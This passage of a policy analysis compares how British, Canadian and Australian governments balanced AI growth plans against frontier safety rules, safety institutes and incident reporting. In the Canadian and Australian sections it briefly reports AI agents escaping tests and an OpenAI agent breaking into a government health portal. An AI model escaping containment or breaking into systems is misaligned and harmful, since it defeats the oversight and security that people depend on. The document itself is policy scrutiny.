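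He defended these goals as an "asymmetric bet". If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from the data centres and the trained people. If progress continued, a country without a stake in advanced AI would have to live with decisions made abroad. He therefore judged underinvesting to be much riskier than overinvesting. This is a reasonable argument about the risk of wasting money, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on guarding against the AI systems themselves, which become more dangerous if progress continues and the bet pays off.

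The plan has no totals by subject, so the tally below is unofficial. It counts each recommendation once, under the heading where Clifford put it, but splits up the eight under his joint heading for regulation, safety and assurance. Of these, recommendations about the law or the conduct of regulators count as regulation, and those about testing AI systems or researching their risks count as safety. The remaining one, on the future of the Alan Turing Institute, a national research body, counts as neither.

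| Main concern | Recommendations | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 31–49 | 19 | A service to spread successful government pilots |
| Skills and talent | 14–22 | 9 | An AI scholarship on the scale of the Rhodes |
| Data | 7–13 | 7 | At least five valuable public datasets opened to AI researchers |
| Infrastructure | 1–6 | 6 | At least 20 times more public AI computing capacity by 2030 |
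| Regulation | 24–28 | 5 | Yearly reports from regulators on how they have helped innovation |
| Safety | 23, 29 | 2 | Continued support and growth for the AI Safety Institute |
| National champions | 50 | 1 | A state unit to invest in and work with frontier companies |
| Research institutions | 30 | 1 | A review of what the Alan Turing Institute could do |

Safety accounts for between one and four of the 50 recommendations, depending on how they are classified. A stricter reader could count recommendation 29, on assurance, as adoption, and a more generous one could add recommendation 5, on data centre security, and recommendation 26, on safe innovation. The number of recommendations is only a rough guide to their importance. National champions have a single recommendation but take up a third of the plan's structure, and ministers later provided up to £500 million for them.

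In recommendation 23, Clifford asked the government to "continue to support and grow" the institute and its research on model testing, the science of safety and how society can withstand AI's effects. He praised the institute as a source of international influence. He also wrote that it was "essential to act quickly" to make clear how the state would regulate frontier models, and that any new rules should preserve the trust the institute had built with developers. He did not say what the rules should require, and he did not discuss biological weapons, cyber attacks by AI or loss of human control, the dangers that had led Sunak to hold the summit.

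Clifford's proposals for regulators were mostly meant to make them more helpful to business. He wanted ministers to fund regulators' AI expertise, tell them to enable "safe AI innovation" and make them publish what they had done for growth. If these measures failed, he said, the government should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could let companies pilot AI products that existing sector rules would prevent, and would take on the liability. This was the most radical legal change in the plan, and its purpose was to relax rules, though Clifford suggested trying it at small scale first.

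AI assurance means the tools and services that check whether an AI system works as its maker claims. Clifford wanted more public investment in it, including an expansion of the institute's grants for research on wider risks to society. His stated aim was to "increase trust and adoption". The same test can help a hospital choosing software and a government worried about dangerous models, but a funder who cares mainly about adoption will probably pay for more tests that suit buyers like the hospital.

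### How the government answered

Keir Starmer's government responded to the plan on the day it was published. In the response, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ministers marked 47 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree". Those two concerned a dataset of British media and visas for graduates of top AI universities. Ministers gave no verdict on recommendation 24, on copyright, and pointed to a consultation they had already opened. TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) gives the usual summary, that Starmer accepted all 50 recommendations. That slightly overstates the response, though the government did take all 50 forward if consulting the public on copyright counts.

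Many of the agreements committed ministers to very little. The government gave the same answer to six of the seven data recommendations, that DSIT would "explore how it will take forward this recommendation". When Clifford asked the government to "procure smartly from the AI ecosystem", officials repeated his wording as a description of what DSIT would do. He wanted ministers to require all regulators to report each year on innovation, but ministers agreed only to "request" reports from those with significant AI activities.

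On the institute and frontier safety, by contrast, ministers promised more than Clifford's growth review had recommended. They agreed to settle the institute's funding in the coming spending reviews, to consult on legislation covering the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and to make the institute a statutory body. They gave spring 2025 as the date for these commitments, most of which repeated what Kyle had told Parliament six months earlier.

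### Thirty-eight out of fifty

In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (January 2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the government had met its own "commitments against" 38 of the 50 actions. These commitments were often to publish a strategy, set up a unit or choose a site, which is easier than achieving what Clifford wanted. For example, the government had designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get easier planning and better access to power, but bringing the zones "from designation to delivery" was still one of its aims for 2026.

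Outside commentators accepted the number of completed actions, but some questioned its importance. techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK's AI Opportunities Action* (2026) welcomed the progress but argued that the real measure would be how widely people used AI, not how many actions the government had completed on paper. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* (2026), Feng Li, a business school professor, more bluntly called the anniversary messages a "predictable flurry of reassurance".

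The government made slower progress on regulation. Davé (2026) wrote in *AI Report Card Update!*, an article for the law firm Lewis Silkin, that it had met only half of the regulation recommendations. The government's progress report confirms that 38 recommendations were met overall but gives no separate total for regulation, so the half is Davé's reading. *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard* (Hersey, 2026) similarly found the least progress in the plan's regulatory aims. If Davé was counting all eight recommendations under Clifford's joint heading, the government had met four of them, compared with 34 of the other 42.

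Most of this shortfall was not neglect of safety. Davé's examples of unfinished work are copyright reform and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed. The government had only asked for evidence on its largest sandbox, the AI Growth Lab, which would cover products "that current regulation hinders". Someone worried about frontier AI might welcome a delay in relaxing such rules.

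### A new name and more money

In February 2025, a month after the plan came out, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its new remit focused on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and left out bias and freedom of speech. Clifford had not recommended this. He had used the old name throughout the plan and asked ministers to protect what the institute had built.

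For people concerned with present harms, the change was a loss, since a well-staffed public body would now focus less on discrimination. Its effect on frontier safety is harder to see. Clifford had listed the institute's research as model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience. A year later, under the institute's new name, the government described the work it was funding in nearly the same terms, as "frontier model testing, foundational safety and societal resilience". The institute also ran an international project on alignment, which is research into keeping an AI system's goals and behaviour in line with what people intend. This suggests that it had not given up on safety.

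The institute's £240 million award came from the 2025 spending review. By January 2026, it had tested 30 frontier models, according to the progress report. One of the plan's clearest contributions to safety, helping the institute recruit, came from its chapter on talent. In recommendation 20, Clifford asked for a government headhunting team as good as those of the top AI companies, and suggested the institute as one of the places it might recruit for. The government set up the team, with recruiters from companies such as Google DeepMind, and credits it with expanding the institute's technical staff to more than 100.

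The growth programmes received far more than the institute. Ministers committed £2 billion to public computing power and up to £500 million to the new Sovereign AI Unit, so the institute's award was a little under a tenth of the two combined. This ratio overstates the difference in priority, because supercomputers cost more than researchers and the sums may cover different periods. Spending within safety and assurance may be a better guide to priorities. Most of that money went to frontier AI, with the institute receiving more than twenty times the £11 million in the government's new fund for innovation in AI assurance.

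### The bill that did not appear

The government has made much less progress on the promised legislation. Kyle said in July 2024 that he would consult on it shortly. Deloitte noted in a legal briefing that the government was still saying "shortly" around the time the plan came out. The response then gave spring 2025 as the date. The January 2026 progress report describes the institute's money, staff and research at some length, but its section on safety and regulation mentions neither the consultation nor the plan to make the institute a statutory body. Hersey wrote a few days later that the government was not planning any dedicated AI legislation.

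Davé writes that stronger AI legislation "wasn't in last year's commitments". It wasn't among Clifford's 50 recommendations, but the government did commit to it in its response to recommendation 23. A reader who looks only at the figure of 38 out of 50 could therefore miss the broken promise that mattered most for frontier safety.

She suspects that the cause was the "Washington effect", in which the American government's caution about regulating AI discouraged other countries, most clearly Britain, from passing their own laws. This is plausible because a British law on frontier models would mainly affect American companies, and ministers wanted those companies to build data centres in Britain and to keep giving the institute early access to their models. The timing of some other decisions also fits. Kyle renamed the institute within days of Britain joining the United States in declining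 to sign the Paris summit declaration.

But the bill was already late when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, a week after the British response. Kyle had promised to launch a consultation shortly, but nearly six months had passed without one, and for more than three of those months nobody knew who would win the American election. Caution about America may explain why ministers dropped the bill in 2025, but it explains less well why they had not consulted on it in 2024, when they commissioned a growth review, negotiated its text and prepared replies to 50 recommendations.

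Davé suspects the Washington effect but cites no minister or official who confirms it. Governments seldom announce that they have dropped a law to please an ally, so the lack of confirmation proves little either way.

### Did the review displace safety?

The argument that the plan pushed AI safety down the government's priorities starts with what ministers said. On the day it was published, Kyle told MPs that "we have led the world on AI safety" and that Britain now had a responsibility to lead in "seizing the opportunities of AI" (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025). He lists growth zones, computing power, an energy council and a team to support national champions, and calls the plan a top priority for the prime minister, but he doesn't mention the frontier bill. Heywood said at the time that the government's approach "downplays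 risk and focuses on the positive".

Under the plan, officials also had 50 actions with dates, a unit to chase them, regular reports to the technology secretary and eventually a public dashboard. Clifford was an adviser in Downing Street until the end of July 2025, according to UKTN's *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister's AI advisor* (2025). The frontier bill had none of this. It appeared only in the answer to one recommendation, and that recommendation could look like a success because the institute was growing. A department with a limited number of experienced AI officials will tend to work on what it has to report on, and this is probably the most likely way the review harmed safety, if it did.

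The other reading is that Kyle wanted a growth plan from the start and chose Clifford to write one. Most of the evidence from July 2024 supports this. In the press release that launched the review, DSIT's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, Kyle says that Clifford shares his ambition for AI's opportunities, and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, calls growth the government's "number one mission". Ministers had already excluded safety from the remit and softened the wording on the bill. A different reviewer, given the same questions, would probably have produced a similar list, and might have left out the institute.

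Clifford, who had a background in AI safety, presented the institute as one of Britain's strengths and asked for it to grow. An investor without that background could easily have treated it as a cost, or as an obstacle to the companies he wanted to attract. Clifford also connected his case for national champions to safety, arguing that countries with frontier companies would have more influence over how AI systems behave. That argument may be too convenient, because a government that owns part of an AI company also has a financial reason to go easy on it. Still, it gave a minister who cared mostly about growth a reason to keep paying for safety research.

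The second reading explains the institute better. If the review had displaced safety, the institute should have ended up with less money or a narrower research programme on frontier risks, and neither happened. The first reading is stronger on legislation, though the plan's text isn't to blame, because Clifford asked ministers to act quickly on frontier regulation and they didn't. The review may have made the delay easier for the government by giving it a popular AI policy to talk about while the bill slipped. Showing that the review caused the delay would require knowing what Kyle's department would have done without it, which can't be determined from the published documents.

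## What became of the safety advice in Canada's expert consultation?

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, consulted far more widely than Peter Kyle had in Britain. On 26 September 2025 he announced a month of public consultation and a 28-member AI Strategy Task Force to advise on a new national strategy. The Government of Canada (2025) presented the exercise as a way to achieve the country's AI ambition and secure its digital sovereignty. By the end of 2026, ministers had adopted much of the advice on chatbots, children and consumer trust, but not the proposals for legal duties on companies that build frontier AI. Most of their new money for frontier safety came months after the strategy.

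### Eight themes and 30 days

Solomon's Liberal party had already tried to regulate AI through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which covered systems used in sensitive settings. The bill failed in the previous Parliament, and Solomon suggested that he would not revive it in full. The task force could therefore advise on regulation almost from scratch.

The innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), divided the members among eight themes: research and talent, adoption, commercialisation, growing Canadian companies, safe AI and public trust, education, infrastructure, and security. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists four people under safe AI and public trust: Mary Wells, an engineering dean; Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian model developer Cohere; Taylor Owen, who directs a technology think tank at McGill University; and Doyin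 Adeyemi, a law and business student. Adoption, commercialisation and company growth together had 10 members.

Members and the public answered the same 26 questions. The safety questions covered how Canada could build trust in AI, which rules and standards would make AI products trustworthy, and how to involve citizens. The security questions covered emerging risks and cyber defence. None of the 26 mentioned frontier models, testing before release or loss of control, so anyone who wanted to discuss these had to raise them unprompted.

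The consultation ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organisations responded, a record for the ministry. The task force submitted 32 reports, since some members wrote more than one.

### How the ministry used AI to read the answers

The public's submissions contained over 64,600 answers. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes how officials condensed them. The survey tool SimpleSurvey picked out keywords, topics and sentiment. The ministry's own system then used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to clean the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the results at several stages, and outside researchers commented on the method. Officials put the task force's reports through the same process, then paraphrased or copied parts of the output into the public summary. The summary came out on 2 February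 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

ISED claims that the system matched answers to specific "intents", or what the respondent wanted, with a success rate of at least 90%. If that rate held across all answers, the system could have misfiled as many as 6,460 of them. These errors would do little harm if they were random, but more if they fell mainly on unusual or technical answers, which probably included worries about frontier AI. The ministry also called its reporting "unbiased", but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that the ministry did not publish its prompts or explain what counted as a success.

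BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, made the more basic objection that officials described respondents' views without saying who held them or how many did. For example, they wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent. The summary gives no weights and cites no individual submissions. ISED cautioned that the summary was not a detailed account of the consultation, and it published the task force's reports and the public's answers online.

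The summary's main problem for safety policy was that it hid a disagreement. ISED describes "widespread support" among the members for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation with tiers of risk. But in *Canada's AI task force is split*, an article for the business publication The Logic, Hemmadi (2026) found that some members wanted new laws and regulators while others wanted no new rules. Software that looks for common themes will tend to miss such disagreements, because people who disagree about regulation still use the same words. A minister who read only the summary could easily have thought that his advisers agreed about regulation.

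### What the members proposed on safety

Shelly Bruce gave some of the most specific advice on advanced AI. She used to run the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. According to Hemmadi, she wanted minimum security terms for companies that run large or widely used models. These companies would have to set up cyber defences, commission independent assessments, record every component of their systems and report "critical incidents and near-misses". Reporting near misses is important for frontier safety because a developer may prefer to keep quiet about, for example, an AI agent that escapes from a test without doing any damage.

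BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* lists other proposals from Bruce. She wanted to add security to the remit of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which does its own research and funds outside work. She also suggested that Canada offer to host the next big international meeting on AI safety and security, and create an international secretariat.

Cari Covent, a former executive at the retailer Canadian Tire, proposed a national system to track and investigate other AI accidents, such as self-driving car crashes. Sam Ramadori, co-president of LawZero, the non-profit behind Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, had perhaps the closest link to frontier safety research. But the proposal Hemmadi reports from him is a security plan for energy and data infrastructure, which Ramadori saw as increasingly likely military targets.

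The four members assigned to safe AI mostly wrote about present harms. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, dated January 2026, Owen (2026) explains that he narrowed his broad theme to what he considered the core duties of democratic government. He thought ministers could carry out most of his recommendations by amending two frameworks, on online harms and consumer privacy. He also wanted a digital safety commission that could audit the algorithms of social platforms and consumer AI products, issue orders and impose penalties.

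Adeyemi asked for bans like those in the European Union's AI Act, on uses such as live biometric surveillance and systems that judge guilt. She also wanted a law like California's that makes chatbots remind children they are not talking to a person. Wells favoured compulsory codes of practice and audit records for companies, and thought the government should use its purchases to reward firms that met safety criteria.

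Pineau recommended fitting AI into existing laws, with a new unit to help departments write rules for their own sectors. She proposed a "taxonomy of risks" limited to visible, measurable risks that cause material harm, with guidelines for companies on evaluating and reporting them. These limits would keep regulators away from speculation, but they could leave out the dangers that frontier safety researchers worry about most, which they hope to prevent before anyone can measure the harm.

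None of the proposals in Hemmadi's article would have required companies to submit frontier models to a public body before release. The independent assessments Bruce proposed came closest, and they were intended for security.

### The case for growth first

Daniel Debow, who chairs the pro-growth campaign group Build Canada, told Solomon to avoid new regulations because they could "stifle AI adoption". If the government had to regulate, he wanted simple rules within six months. Benjamin Bergen, then head of a lobby group for growing technology companies, argued that Canada was too late to shape the development of the most advanced models and too early to deal with their future uses. Most development does happen abroad, but Canada could still require any company that sells AI in the country to report incidents, wherever it trains its models.

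The members agreed more about the economy. BetaKit found a "remarkably consistent" diagnosis across the reports, that Canada led in research but was slow to turn it into products and lacked computing power. Their remedies varied:

- Garth Gibson, of the data storage company Vdura, proposed national computing facilities, starting with three data centres of 10 megawatts each.
- Adam Keating, who runs the software company CoLab, wanted to tie future research funding to commercial success.
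- Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, suggested five large public projects that would be impossible without AI, such as a drastic cut in healthcare waiting times.

A minister who followed the most common advice in the 348 pages would have begun with computing power, procurement and support for Canadian companies. These proposals don't conflict with safety rules, and some members asked for both.

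### Criticism of the panel and the timetable

In October 2025, while the consultation was still open, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, the digital rights group OpenMedia and dozens of academics signed an open letter against it. They complained that the process was dominated by industry and disregarded known harms, including mass surveillance, racism and damage to labour rights. Some of the letter's supporters later launched a rival "people's consultation", which stayed open until mid-March 2026.

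The law professor Teresa Scassa was more concerned about the timetable. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, she points out that the government did not publish the task force's reports until February, yet never gave the public more time. She argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. In an opinion piece listed by BetaKit (2026), Blair Attard-Frost called the engagement methods "exclusionary and unclear" and warned that Canadians already had little trust in AI.

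Solomon had planned to publish the strategy by the end of 2025 but postponed it because, he said, the ministry needed more time to absorb over 11,000 submissions. In his message at the front of the strategy, he seems to answer the critics. He writes that the government also heard from Indigenous leaders, labour and environmental groups, and people concerned about AI safety and children's welfare, and that the strategy "reflects their voices". He doesn't address the complaint about the number of industry members.

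That complaint looks stronger given what the government did later. By November 2026 it had announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, Pineau's employer, and C$150 million for LawZero, Ramadori's. Cohere had also supplied one of the language models used to process the submissions. This doesn't show that either member influenced the awards. Canada has few AI developers of Cohere's size, and any government that wanted a national champion would have considered it. The LawZero award also shows that a panel member's organisation can gain from spending on safety as well as growth.

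### What "AI for All" included

The government published its strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets out six pillars:

1. protecting Canadians and democracy;
2. giving people AI skills;
3. spreading adoption;
4. building computing power and other foundations under Canadian control;
5. growing Canadian companies;
6. forming alliances with trusted countries.

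The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls security and safety "paramount". Protection is the strategy's first pillar, and ministers justify it largely by arguing that people will not adopt technology they don't trust. They cite a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and report that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity.

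The strategy sets firmer targets for growth than for safety. The government aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and, by 2031, to help create up to 250,000 jobs and build a world-leading supercomputer. It also lists protecting Canadians from AI risks among its promised outcomes, but gives no number or date. Business adoption was already rising quickly. It reached 19.2% in a survey from the second quarter of 2026, which covered the previous 12 months, so the strategy can have contributed little to that rise.

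The main commitment on frontier safety was C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute so it could track emerging risks, do more technical research and evaluate AI models. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised that these evaluations would be "transparent". The strategy leaves open which models the institute will evaluate, whether companies have to give it access, and what happens if it finds a serious danger. CFJC Today, a local news site, called the whole strategy "light on timelines and details".

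The institute's C$50 million is less than 2% of the strategy's initial C$2.7 billion, and less than the UK AI Security Institute receives in one year. A breakdown by the website New Space Economy shows C$700 million for affordable computing power and C$500 million for a technology growth fund. A programme to help artists and other creators use AI also received C$50 million.

The table compares six of the members' proposals with the strategy and with what the government had done by December 2026.

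| Proposal | Member | "AI for All", June 2026 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add security to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's remit | Bruce | C$50 million for tracking risks, research and model evaluations | A further C$2 million for research on cyber defence |
| Make companies report critical incidents and near misses | Bruce | Incident reporting is an aim, but has no action attached | ISED had asked the public whether reporting should be compulsory |
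| Set minimum security terms for large or widely used models | Bruce | Cooperation with frontier companies on cyber and national security threats | No such duty in the AI-related bills that ISED describes |
| Create a trust label for AI tools | Olivier Blais, of the consultancy Moov AI | A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme | ISED was developing the programme |
| Create a digital safety regulator with power to penalise companies | Owen | New online safety laws | Solomon had proposed a Canadian Digital Safety Commission |
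| Ban uses such as live biometric surveillance | Adeyemi | No such ban among the actions on protection | No such ban in the AI-related bills that ISED describes |

The closest matches are the trust label and the regulator, and neither is mainly about frontier AI. The task force may not deserve much credit for the regulator. Owen had advised an earlier Liberal government on what became its online harms policy, so ministers already knew the idea when they appointed him to the task force. Public respondents had also asked for certification. Bruce's proposals were the most relevant to frontier models. Ministers funded the institute but left out the duties on companies.

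### New bills and an open question

After the strategy came out, ISED published a consultation paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, which lists the laws the government was pursuing. Parliament had recently passed two of them, on sexualised deepfakes and on AI-enabled misinformation in elections. The government had also introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, and Bill C-36, on privacy. Much as Adeyemi had asked, Bill C-34 would require safeguards against chatbots that pose as humans, encourage emotional dependency or promote self-harm.

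In September Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" to enforce the new rules. *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, published by BetaKit, reports that the proposed commission could issue binding orders and fine companies up to C$10 million or 3% of their global revenue. The rules concern privacy, social media and chatbots. As ISED describes them, they would not require a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

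The consultation paper returns to incident reporting at least eight months after Bruce recommended making it compulsory. Officials explain that a company has a strong incentive to stay silent if a report could expose it to lawsuits or regulatory action. They note that aviation addresses this with voluntary, confidential reports that protect the people who make them from most liability. For AI, they consider compulsory reporting, a voluntary no-blame system, or a mixture of the two, and they ask who should report and how serious an incident must be. These are sensible questions, and a badly drafted requirement could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. But the government had already consulted experts on AI safety once, and it was now asking whether any further action was needed.

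### A change of emphasis in the autumn

By September 2026, after the summer's escapes by AI agents, Canadian ministers were talking about frontier AI much more directly than they had in the strategy. Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. On 22 September Solomon said he had discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* quotes him saying that safe AI "will require global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation".

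Testing models before release would go further than anything in the strategy's section on safety. It also resembles Bruce's international secretariat, though the timing and Carney's comparison with the Financial Stability Board suggest that ministers were responding to events. A body that, like the Board, only makes recommendations could not stop a company from releasing a model that failed its tests.

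Reporters asked Solomon the next day whether Canada was leading on AI safety. He pointed to the chatbot rules and the C$150 million for Bengio's work, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. That award, announced in September together with €100 million from Germany, is three times what the strategy gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute. However, it funds research at a non-profit and gives the government no new power to examine companies' models.

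The 5 November budget showed that growth was still the larger priority. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) describes plans to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity, more than 16 times what Gibson suggested as a start. It also restates the investment in Cohere, which could be worth more than ten times the LawZero award.

The institute received its further C$2 million on 3 December, days after the government reported an AI-enabled attack on its own systems. The attack had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents. Solomon said the money would help researchers understand such attacks and strengthen the security of AI agents. This focus brought the institute closer to the security role Bruce had wanted for it. *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (Global News, 2026) reports that Solomon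 also called for the international board to be set up "very quickly", but would not say whether other countries had agreed to it.

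## How did Australia's reviews weigh binding rules against adoption?

Separate reviews in Australia gave ministers opposite advice on whether AI needed its own law, whereas Canada's advisers disagreed within a single task force. The Labor government first proposed binding rules for high-risk uses of AI, then shelved them and relied on existing law. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal, the government promised binding rules for the companies that build frontier AI.

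### The guardrails proposal

In 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked the public how the government should reduce AI's risks and support responsible use. The department was consulting on its own policy, so this wasn't an independent review, but it framed the later debate. The OECD's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2025) summarises the interim response of 17 January 2024. Ministers chose not to legislate straight away. They would consider mandatory guardrails (legal duties) for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, and would leave low-risk uses largely alone. This let them offer worried voters protection and businesses freedom, as long as people could agree on what counted as high-risk.

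Ed Husic, then the industry minister, took advice from an expert group and published a proposal for 10 guardrails in September 2024. The Australian Government (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment. Husic justified the proposal by saying that Australians wanted stronger protections, and the government also argued that its new guidance would help firms grow and attract investment. At the launch, according to the Australian Government's transcript, he said of his advisers that the proposal was "stronger thanks to their work and their views". Ministers often praise their advisers at launches, and the remark doesn't show whether any of them had opposed guardrails altogether.

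The government took the proposal seriously. In November 2024, the guardrails were still the department's main economy-wide AI project, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Policy and regulatory environment*.

### The Senate committee's case for a new law

While Husic was preparing his proposal, the Senate began its own inquiry. It created a Select Committee on Adopting AI in March 2024 to examine the "opportunities and impacts" of AI uptake, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The remit was broad enough for the committee to report on growth, safety or both.

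The first three of the committee's 13 recommendations, listed in Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), were about binding rules. The committee wanted a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, which was one of the options in Husic's paper. It recommended that the law define "high-risk" by general principles, with a list of examples that could grow, and that the list explicitly include general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

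Recommendation 3 mattered most for frontier AI. A law that regulates specific uses of AI can easily miss the developer of a general-purpose model, because the model has no single use and the developer may never meet the people it affects. But the committee's solution, read literally, would have treated a small company's language model as high-risk along with the most capable systems in the world.

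The committee worried mainly about deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, as Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024) reports. Muscat's *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (2024) reports that the committee also warned that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" because people do not fully understand what it can do.

Two senators from the opposition Liberal–National Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, they accused the government of neglecting AI's threats but wanted any safeguards to leave room for new jobs and higher productivity.

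Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI* describes the campaign group's submission, which asked the committee for an Australian institute to evaluate advanced systems and research their safety. None of the committee's 13 recommendations included this idea. A year later, the government announced such an institute but declined to write the law that the committee wanted.

### The Productivity Commission's case for waiting

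Weeks after the Senate report, the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission to examine data and digital technology. In the terms of reference, reproduced in the commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology*, he asked for "productivity-enhancing reforms". The commissioners therefore treated regulation as one of several things that might help or hinder growth, whereas Husic's department had treated it as a way to prevent harm.

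In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission predicted that AI would probably raise multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and capital combined, by more than 2.3% over a decade. That would mean labour productivity growth of about 4.3% (Pollock, 2025, *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*). These gains depend on businesses adopting AI and investors funding it, and the Commission thought that poorly designed rules could discourage both without making anyone better off.

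It proposed that the government take things in a particular order, which an article in Startup Daily sets out:

1. Review existing laws to see whether they cover the problems that AI adoption might cause, or could do so.
2. Consider changing the rules only where this review finds a clear gap.
3. Introduce rules specific to the technology only as a last resort.

The Commission also wanted the government to pause the mandatory guardrails. Its final report kept the same approach, which Dawson and Amir (2026) summarise in *Harnessing data and digital technology* as adopting only the AI measures that a gap analysis proves necessary.

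This argument is persuasive for harms that are much the same with or without AI. A bank that refuses loans to women because of their sex breaks discrimination law even if software made the decision, and a second law about the software might add only paperwork. The Treasury had also found that Australians had the same strong consumer protections for AI products as for other goods and services.

The Human Technology Institute (2025), a research body at the University of Technology Sydney, replied that Australia needed to regulate proactively. It warned that otherwise the gains from AI might not reach ordinary people, harms might go unaddressed, and the country could miss many of the benefits the Commission wanted. How far regulation helps or slows adoption is partly an empirical question, but the reply shows that the Commission had considered the harm from regulating too early more carefully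 than the harm from regulating too late.

A stronger reply for frontier AI is that a gap in the law may go unnoticed until it leads to harm. The Commission's review would look for problems that arise from adopting AI, but an agent that escapes from a test can damage an organisation that has never adopted the developer's products. If the damage could be severe, a government that waits for proof of a gap may allow serious harm before it acts. The Commission could fairly answer that its method permits a new law once someone has found the gap, and that a hasty law might regulate the wrong companies for years.

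### The National AI Plan

On 2 December 2025 the Australian Government published its National AI Plan and paused work on the guardrails. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that this had "given business what it wants", though he thought ministers had also listened to unions. In *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on risk, ministers made existing law "the foundation" for dealing with AI and left each regulator responsible for its own field. They said they would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation were needed.

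The plan follows the Productivity Commission's advice closely enough to suggest influence. The interim report had been public since August, so ministers had nearly four months to consider it. The final report came too late to shape the plan, since the Commission submitted it on 10 December and released it on the 19th, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*. By then the Commission could point out that the government had already committed to using existing law. The change of industry minister may also have mattered. Tim Ayres, who released the plan, had replaced Husic and might have dropped his predecessor's project even without the Commission's advice.

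The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the plan. Campaigners called it a "great start" in Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), but said its leadership and focus would be critical. The institute covers both "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build them, and "downstream" harms to people who encounter AI in use. It tests frontier models, shares what it learns with ministers and regulators, and works with institutes abroad.

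Ministers gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The initial funding averages about A$7.5 million a year, a small fraction of its British counterpart's budget. The four-year total is also less than the A$47 million the government was spending on a programme to train graduates in AI and other emerging technologies.

### Sixteen months for a reply

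The Australian Government (2026) responded to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the final report. Officials sorted the recommendations into seven themes and wrote a general account of government policy under each. They grouped the first three recommendations with four others from the final report and several from the interim report and individual senators. They did not state whether ministers accept or reject any of the recommendations on high-risk AI.

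| Recommendation | What ministers offered | What this committed them to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI | Existing laws as the foundation, and further action if frontier AI requires it | No dedicated law |
| 2. A definition of "high-risk" based on principles, with a list of examples | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| 3. General-purpose models on the list of high-risk uses | An institute that monitors and tests frontier models | Funding for the institute, but no new duties for developers |
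| 5. AI that affects rights at work within the definition | Talks with unions and employers, and support for an inquiry into employment standards | More consultation |
| 12. A consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services, in line with the guardrails | A framework that the Attorney-General's Department is developing | Rules for the state's own decisions, with no date |

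The government's response effectively rejected recommendation 1. Its answer to recommendation 3 was more substantial, because the institute could learn things about general-purpose models that a statutory list would not reveal. However, the government wrote that the institute "will not be a regulator", so, like its British counterpart, it could not compel tests or stop releases.

The government's response did include some binding rules. It had committed to a digital duty of care for online services, and from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the Privacy Act would have to explain in their privacy policies how they used personal information in certain automated decisions. But the privacy requirement came from a 2024 law, and neither measure was aimed at frontier AI.

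### Mandatory standards, mostly for data centres

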